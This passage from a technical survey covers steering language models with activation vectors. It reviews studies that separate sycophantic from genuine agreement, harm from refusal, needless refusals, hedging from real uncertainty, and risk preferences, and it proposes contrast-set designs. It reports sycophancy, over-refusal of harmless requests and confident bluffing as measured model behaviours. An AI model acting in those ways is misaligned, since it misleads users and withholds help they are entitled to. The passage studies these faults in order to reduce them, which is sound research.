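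However, the random division is a weak control because it puts every topic in both groups. In the division between tastes and facts, one group of activations came from topics such as pets and seasons and the other from topics such as vaccines and evolution, so the low overlap could reflect the difference in topics. A fairer control would keep each topic in one group but mix tastes and facts within both.

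### Separating sycophantic from genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided the topic problem by using the same questions for genuine and sycophantic agreement. Their examples covered arithmetic and simple facts. The user's claim was right in some examples and wrong in others, and only some responses included praise. For each behaviour, the target set contained every response that showed it, and the reference set contained all the others. Genuine agreement was therefore part of the reference set for sycophantic agreement. They recorded activations at the token that ends the response.

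In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the vectors separated the two kinds of agreement moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8. Between layers 20 and 30, the AUROC was above 0.97. The cosine between the two vectors fell from about 0.99 in the first ten layers to 0.07 by layer 25, so the model seems to represent agreement in general before it distinguishes the two kinds. The cosine between the praise vector and each of these vectors was below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

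Steering was also selective. In Qwen3 30B, adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over all layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The praise vector changed praise by 9.3 points and the other behaviours by at most 0.4. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering was less selective for praise, which changed by 38.8 points while another behaviour changed by 7.9. It was still selective for sycophantic agreement, which changed by 7.1 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the other behaviours.

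These experiments mostly tested increasing sycophancy, whereas a developer wants to reduce it. The models knew all the answers, so sycophantic agreement started near 0% and could only rise. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the vector lowered these figures to 45.3% and 6.0%. Genuine agreement was already so low that this result can't show whether subtracting the vector would preserve it.

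### Why one vector was selective and the other was not

The choice of reference set could by itself explain the different results. In a made-up example, an activation holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer agrees with the user, and the second is 1 if the answer is false. Genuine agreement is then (1, 0), sycophantic agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 0) and incorrect disagreement (0, 1).

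| Contrast | Vector |
|---|---|
| Agreement minus disagreement | (1, 0) |
| Sycophantic agreement minus the other three | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Genuine agreement minus the other three | (0.67, −0.67) |

Subtracting the first vector pushes the model to disagree, whether or not the user is right. Subtracting the second pushes it both to disagree and to tell the truth. Those two effects favour a correction when the user is wrong but oppose each other when the user is right, so the model can still agree with a correct user.

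The second and third vectors have a cosine of 0, close to the measured 0.07. If falsehood added only 0.07 to the second number, as it might in an early layer, their cosine would be 0.99. The example therefore reproduces the main findings of Vennemeyer and colleagues without a special representation of sycophancy, since the model would only need to represent whether it agrees and whether its answer is true. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against this simpler account. Probes trained to detect when a model abandons a correct answer produced a direction that overlapped only slightly with known directions for truthfulness.

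Yang and colleagues also saw steering produce general agreement rather than agreement with the user. In a third of their test questions, siding with the user meant choosing "Disagree", but strong steering towards sycophancy still made the models lean towards "Agree". The researchers had balanced the answer letters, which also balanced the two words in these questions. But "Agree" was always option A, so the models may have favoured the letter rather than the word.

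The layer probably matters as well. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. One layer at a time, they replaced the last prompt token's activation with the corresponding activation from a prompt without the opinion. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, and the model selected its answer only after layer 16. That token may therefore contain little that separates the two kinds of agreement at layer 8, where Buchan built the main vector.

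But Buchan's vector for layer 16 also reduced agreement with correct facts, so an early layer can't be the whole explanation. The model is also an unlikely cause, because selective steering worked in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. The main cause is therefore probably the contrast set, and the layer probably limits how much a better contrast set can help.

To test whether the layer or the contrast was responsible, someone could build the agree-minus-disagree vector and the sycophantic agreement vector in Llama 3.1 8B from the same factual questions, layers and tokens, then subtract each one in prompts where genuine and sycophantic agreement are both common. If subtracting the agree-minus-disagree vector preserved genuine agreement from layer 20 onwards, the layer was responsible. If genuine agreement survived only when the sycophantic agreement vector was subtracted, the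 contrast was responsible. Repeating the test with a mixture of an agreement vector and a truth vector would check the simpler account.

Buchan raises the further possibility that the distinction is easier to use in individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Genadi and colleagues did steer most effectively through a small number of heads in middle layers. Chen and colleagues removed most of the deference in Llama, with little loss of accuracy, by switching off a few earlier heads that carry the user's opinion. Their accuracy tests included either no user opinion or a wrong one, so the results don't show whether the model would still accept a correct one.

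The same heads mattered when the user described an answer without naming it, which suggests they represent the opinion rather than its wording. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Giving in to a user's doubt and accepting a user's stated opinion may therefore need separate contrast sets.

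### Traits, modes and roles

Some researchers divide sycophancy by motive instead of by outcome. People may agree out of warmth, ambition or fear of conflict, and each motive would suggest a different opposite of sycophancy. This division is useful for steering only if the categories predict what the model writes.

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for six personality traits in small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector. The paper reports only cosine similarities and leaves tests of steering for later. If the sycophantic and extraverted examples were both enthusiastic, that shared style could explain the similarity.

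In a larger study, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B three sycophantic personas that agreed with the user either to keep the peace, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations as each persona and as a neutral assistant, and the researchers subtracted the neutral activation from the persona's activation for the same situation. Linear probes then identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards. However, each persona had its own system prompt, so the probes could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. A probe still reached 96.7% without personas, when only the situation supplied the pressure, but it may have recognised the kind of pressure rather than the kind of deference.

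The personas were much harder to distinguish in writing. A language model judge choosing among five conditions, including the neutral assistant and an anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time. It identified approval-seeking in 72% of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7%, which is close to chance. Adding the eight main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a persona's directions had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. The researchers did not try to steer the model from one persona to another. So far, only the approval-seeking persona has a good case for its own vector, perhaps because flattery is easy to see in the text.

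Flattery has the same problem with opposites as agreement, since some praise is deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore measure how far praise exceeds what the situation warrants:

excess = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The better a user's contribution is relative to what one would expect from that person, the more praise it warrants. A child who adds 5 and 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does the same. This score identified responses that people had labelled as excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a general-purpose judge. In the earlier steering experiments, all the praise was deliberately excessive, such as calling a professor brilliant for a simple subtraction. The reference set included lukewarm remarks but no deserved praise, so subtracting that vector might also remove encouragement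 that a child has earned.

A role can reduce deference without being its opposite. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested published vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, each contrasting the role with the model's default manner. On average, these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B. The role vectors were made without examples of sycophancy, and their cosines with the purpose-built vector were below 0.17 in absolute value. In Qwen, however, random vectors of the same length had about 40% of the role vectors' effect.

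The names of the roles did not reliably predict their effects. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator hardly increased sycophancy. Adding the scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required subtracting the vector.

Kelkar and colleagues also tested Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims. The model still gave the right fact every time when steered with the skeptic, judge or purpose-built vector. But the grader checked whether the answer contained the right fact, not whether it agreed with the claim, so an answer could object to a correct claim, then confirm it, and still pass.

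### A contrast set for deference

Like the one for honesty, a contrast set for deference should contain all four cells of its grid. With the subscripts S for sycophantic agreement, G for genuine agreement, C for correct disagreement and I for incorrect disagreement, the two effects are

agreement = [(μ_S − μ_C) + (μ_G − μ_I)] / 2

falsehood = [(μ_S − μ_C) − (μ_G − μ_I)] / 2

The user's claim cancels, as the instruction did for honesty. The vector to subtract is a mixture of the two effects:

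v = agreement + γ × falsehood

With γ = 1, this is μ_S − μ_C, the difference between accepting a wrong claim and correcting it. If subtracting v also reduces genuine agreement, a larger γ should help because it pushes harder towards the true answer. This follows from the made-up numbers above and still needs to be tested in a real model.

To build and test the set:

1. Start with claims that the user states outright. Make separate sets for "Are you sure?" and for praise, and include deserved praise in the reference set for the latter.

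2. Keep only questions that the model reliably answers correctly without an opinion. Save some that it gets wrong for testing, because a user who supplies the right answer should still be able to change its mind.

3. Write one correct and one incorrect claim for each question in the same style, and insert both answers after each claim. The answers should state the fact instead of saying "yes" or "I agree". Otherwise the vector may encode those words.

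4. As with honesty, take the activations from the answers and not from the last prompt token. Use the end of each answer, and try several middle layers, where the two kinds of agreement separate.

5. Steer on new questions with the user on the right side and on the wrong side, under both friendly and neutral framings. Measure the log-odds of agreeing as well as the rate, because a rate near 100% can hide a large loss of confidence. Add matters of taste, with both sides of each topic.

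Before steering, the model also needs to accept a fair number of both the wrong and the correct claims in the test prompts. The test can't show an improvement if the model never accepts wrong claims, or the damage if it rarely accepts correct ones.

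## Worked example: caution

For honesty and deference, one grid of examples was enough. Caution needs more than one, because the word covers at least five behaviours. Suppose someone describes a wild mushroom to a model and asks what it is. A cautious model might notice that the question could end in a poisoning, decline to answer, write "probably a chanterelle", say that it is only 40% sure, or advise against eating the mushroom. Each behaviour suggests a different contrast:

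| Sense of "cautious" | Target set | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing possible harm | Harmful requests | Harmless requests on the same subjects |
| Declining | Replies that decline | Helpful replies to requests of the same kind |
| Hedging | "It's probably a chanterelle" | "It's a chanterelle" |
| Expressing uncertainty | "I'm 40% sure" | "I'm 95% sure", about the same answer |
| Avoiding risk | Choosing a sure gain | Choosing a gamble with the same average payoff |

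The opposite of caution can be recklessness, ordinary helpfulness or confidence. When a user asks about a mushroom, a reckless model recommends eating it, an ordinarily helpful one identifies it, and a confident one leaves "probably" out of its answer. If a developer wants bolder wording but builds the steering vector from careful and reckless advice, the model may recommend eating the mushroom.

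### Why harm and refusal get mixed up

The usual contrast for this kind of caution subtracts activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones, at the last token of the prompt. But a chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the two labels nearly alias. If it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the mean difference is

v = harm + 0.85 × refusal

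Researchers use different names for the result. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) calls it the refusal direction, while *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) calls a harmful-minus-harmless vector the harm axis.

Standard datasets add their own confounds. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the prompts in a popular set of harmful prompts all end in a full stop, while those in a popular harmless set usually don't. Punctuation alone separated the two sets almost perfectly until he removed it.

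*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps harm out of its refusal vector by subtracting harmful requests the model answers from harmful requests it refuses. This holds harm only roughly constant, since the model may answer the milder requests.

### Evidence that models encode the two separately

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the last token of the user's request, harmless requests that the model refused had activations close to those of other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, some formatting tokens later, their activations were close to those of refused harmful requests. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1.

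The researchers then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on their blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that saying "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may produce refusal words rather than a true refusal, so the concept of declining may itself need to be split into these two parts.

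In 2026, Kompella and Mahajan found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed the harm direction from malicious requests and matched harmless ones, and the refusal direction from replies that refused or complied. The absolute cosine between the two directions was at most 0.10 in every layer. The harm signal separated refused from answered requests best at layer 9 of 19. The change in activation that accompanied a refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer, though activations there are generally unusually long.

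Steering with the harm direction at layer 10 as the model generated each token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Random vectors of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The refusal direction was another that detected its concept well but did not steer the model reliably.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied the layers of 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each layer first runs attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Probes detected harm better from attention's output than from the feed-forward network's, especially in early layers. To study refusal, the researchers measured how much more each output favoured words of refusal over words of compliance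 when the request was harmful than when it was harmless. In all 18 post-trained models, the feed-forward networks contributed more to this difference than attention did.

Post-training didn't systematically make harm easier to detect, so these models seem to learn to recognise harm before they are trained to refuse. It did strengthen the feed-forward contribution in every model, and the last quarter of the layers' share of the positive contribution rose from 23% to 64%.

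The angle between the two directions is weaker evidence than the division between layers, because it depends on where researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer computed harmful-minus-harmless directions from all the tokens of a prompt and from its last token alone. Although both directions came from the same contrast, they were about 73° apart in four small models, a cosine of roughly 0.3. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and a refusal direction read later in the text in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. When both directions were read at the user's request, where overlapping contrasts defined them, the cosine was 0.977.

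The relationship between harm and refusal can also vary by layer. *HARC* (2026) found the two tightly coupled in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and most separate in the late layers, whereas they were at nearly right angles throughout Sarvam-30B. The studies differ in model, examples and token, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Model families also differ in other ways. Post-training rotated Llorente-Saguer's harm direction by 73° in Gemma 3, but by only 17° to 39° in the other three families. Reblitz-Richardson swapped only the moral content between the activations for matched requests and measured how much of the effect of a full swap this reproduced. In OLMo-3 7B, it reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal, about as much as a single harm direction did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79% and 85%, so refusal in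 that model seems to depend on broader moral content. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear, and the OLMo gap is uncertain because it is based on 42 pairs of requests. If the gap holds, a contrast set for Llama should include requests that are morally questionable but harmless.

### Needless refusals

Harmless requests that a model refuses are the most useful examples for separating harm from refusal, but the model may still represent them as somewhat harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the model at first represented such requests as harmless. Weng and colleagues found that they scored higher for harm than harmless requests the model answered. These findings can both be true if, for example, needlessly refused requests average 0.3 on a scale where answered harmless requests average 0 and refused harmful ones average 1. Subtracting the answered requests from the needlessly refused ones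 would then leave refusal plus 30% of the harm displacement.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed this difference in Llama 3.1 8B for tasks such as translating or analysing an alarming sentence. Its cosine with the vector for refusing harmful requests was 0.41 at layer 17. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different geometry, but the cosine doesn't require that. If harm and refusal add perpendicular displacements of lengths h and r, the needless-refusal vector is (0, r) and the harmful-refusal vector, which also subtracts answered harmless requests, is (h, r). Their cosine is

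r / √(h² + r²)

which equals 0.41 when h is 2.2 times r. The better evidence for separate kinds is that the needless-refusal vectors differed from task to task. Even so, some answered requests contained nothing alarming, so these vectors may partly encode alarming words.

Compliance isn't always the right opposite of a needless refusal. Goel and colleagues gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts. Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of them. The researchers built a harmful-minus-harmless vector without examples about suicide or self-harm, and it helped predict which posts Phi-4-mini would refuse or deflect. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. The most common fault in the replies was inattention to what the person had said. A response protocol written with clinicians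 reduced both refusals and risky replies. A contrast set for this situation therefore needs replies that attend to what the person said as well as not refusing.

### Hedging and actual uncertainty

A model can hedge about things it knows and sound certain about things it doesn't. To compare wording with actual uncertainty, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had a language model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They measured actual uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the semantic entropy:

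H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers mean the same, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed and actual uncertainty ranged from 0.59 on one set of trivia questions to 0.05 on another.

The hedging vector was the mean difference in activations between questions the model answered with much expressed doubt and questions it answered with little. Adding the vector increased the doubt expressed in answers and subtracting it reduced that doubt, with larger changes at higher strengths. However, the two sets contained different questions, and models tend to hedge on obscure ones, so the vector probably represents question difficulty as well as hedged wording.

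Ji and colleagues then steered more strongly where the model's actual uncertainty exceeded the uncertainty it expressed. Averaged over three datasets, Llama's confidently wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, its correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7 points, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the model no longer giving a wrong answer, and the rest from hedging one. The hedging vector had largely made the model decline to answer. Random vectors also reduced confidently wrong answers, but by less.

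*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) controls for question difficulty by comparing high and low confidence ratings on the same question. It obtains both ratings by varying a note in the prompt about how confident to be. The comparison removes the effect of the question but not of the note, so the vector may partly encode an instruction to sound sure.

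Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. As the steering strength increased in equal steps, its average confidence rose at every step, from 18% at −0.75 to 86% at 0.75. In this test, the model only rated its confidence and did not solve the problems, so steering could not change its accuracy. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, stronger steering made its answers less accurate.

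Miao and Ungar report that the directions for stated confidence and accuracy are nearly perpendicular in Qwen2.5 7B, with a cosine below 0.04. That figure compares the weights of two probes, which are filters rather than patterns. The cosine between the mean differences reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem, so the relationship depends on the prompt and on how the directions are calculated.

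The separation is still useful. Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. In Llama, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

Stating confidence as a number is also different from using words such as "maybe". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) built confidence vectors from answers a few tokens long, after checking that none contained hedging language. Steering with these vectors still changed the confidence the model reported, so vectors for stated confidence can be built from answers without hedging words.

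Confidence can also determine whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a vector by subtracting the model's activations on 25 low-confidence trials from those on 25 high-confidence trials. The model had answered correctly in all 50, so the vector did not capture a difference between correct and incorrect answers.

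As steering moved from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence, the model's abstention rate fell steadily from 66.5% to 7.0%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per hundred questions, it gave about 50 correct answers instead of 20, but also 43 wrong ones instead of 14. The researchers defined confidence as the model's preference for its best answer over abstaining, so the vector may combine confidence with willingness to answer.

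### Risk in choices

A vector derived from words about risk does not necessarily change how much risk a model takes. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) subtracted activations on words about safety from activations on words about risk. The resulting vector had little effect on which gambles Gemma 2 9B chose.

The researchers got better results by using Gemma's own choices. Gemma chose 3,000 times between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one, so the gambles Gemma preferred came up most often among its choices. They then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from Gemma's activations and used its weights as the steering vector. Adding the vector made Gemma more likely to choose, for example, an 80% chance of $4,000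 over a guaranteed $3,000, and subtracting it made this less likely. The main score compares only the two extreme steering strengths, so it doesn't show whether the effect changed gradually with strength.

This vector may represent how attractive a gamble is, and not a taste for risk. In the training choices, a certain $100 would be the best option and involves no risk at all. A fairer test would vary the payoffs, as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does when it measures how steering with emotions affects choices between a gamble and a sure gain. It plots the share of risky choices against

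pG − S

where p is the chance of winning G and S is the sure amount. If a vector makes a model more cautious, the model will need a larger advantage before it gambles. If the vector only makes the choices more random, the curve will flatten instead. No study seems to have tested whether a risk vector also changes hedging or refusals.

### Crossing knowledge with hedging

Hedging helps users only when it appears on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found in a human study that hedging only the wrong answers reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, without significantly affecting acceptance of correct ones. When an estimate of the AI's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, people accepted the wrong answers it failed to flag slightly more often than before (62% instead of 56%).

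A contrast set for "states uncertainty when it is in fact unsure" should therefore cross what the model knows with how it answers:

| | Hedged answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | A: needless doubt, which supplies hedging without ignorance | B: justified confidence, the baseline |
| Model is unsure | C: justified doubt, the behaviour to encourage | D: a bluff, which supplies ignorance without hedging |

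The two effects are

hedging = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

unsureness = [(μ_C − μ_A) + (μ_D − μ_B)] / 2

In a made-up example, let the first number in an activation be 1 if the answer hedges and the second be 1 if the model is unsure. The four cells are then A (1, 0), B (0, 0), C (1, 1) and D (0, 1). The easiest contrast to collect is C − B, because a sensible model already hedges when it is unsure and answers plainly when it is sure. But this contrast gives (1, 1), which mixes hedging with being unsure. Using all four cells separates the two into (1, 0) for hedging and (0, 1) for being unsure.

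Neither vector gives the wanted behaviour by itself. Adding the hedging vector turns the bluff D into C, but it also turns the good answer B into A. One might hope for a single direction that separates the appropriate cells from the inappropriate ones:

match = [(μ_B + μ_C) − (μ_A + μ_D)] / 2

In the example this is (0, 0), so there is nothing to steer with. A real model might have such a direction, and comparing μ_C − μ_D with μ_A − μ_B on fresh questions would show whether the two differ by more than noise. Otherwise, the steering has to depend on the question:

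h' = h + α(s − t)v

Here v is the hedging vector, and s is a probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how unsure the model is. The 	threshold t is the level of s at which the model should start to hedge. With t at 0.5, a question that scores 0.9 gets a push of 0.4αv towards hedging, and one that scores 0.1 gets an equal push away from it. Ji et al. and Miao and Ungar already adjust the strength for each question similarly, but they use vectors built from other contrasts. No study seems to have built a vector from all four cells.

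To fill the cells, one could sample about 20 answers to each question without asking for confidence. A question counts as known if the answers are nearly always right, and as unsure if they vary widely. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong belong in neither row, because its answers show no uncertainty. For each remaining question, the hedged and plain versions should contain the same answer and follow the same prompt, so that difficulty and topic cancel in the hedging vector. The hedges need varied wording, and the plain versions need neutral padding of about the same length, such as "The answer to your question is".

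The unsureness direction needs more care because its two rows contain different questions. Both rows should cover the same subjects, and some of the guesses in the unsure row should be correct. Otherwise, a probe could learn to detect obscure topics or false answers instead of doubt.

None of the cells should contain "I don't know", because that reply declines to answer. The test should separately measure the number of these replies, the number of hedges on known and on unknown questions, and the accuracy of the answers. If steering works as intended, hedging will rise only on the unknown questions, while accuracy and the number of "I don't know" replies will stay about the same.
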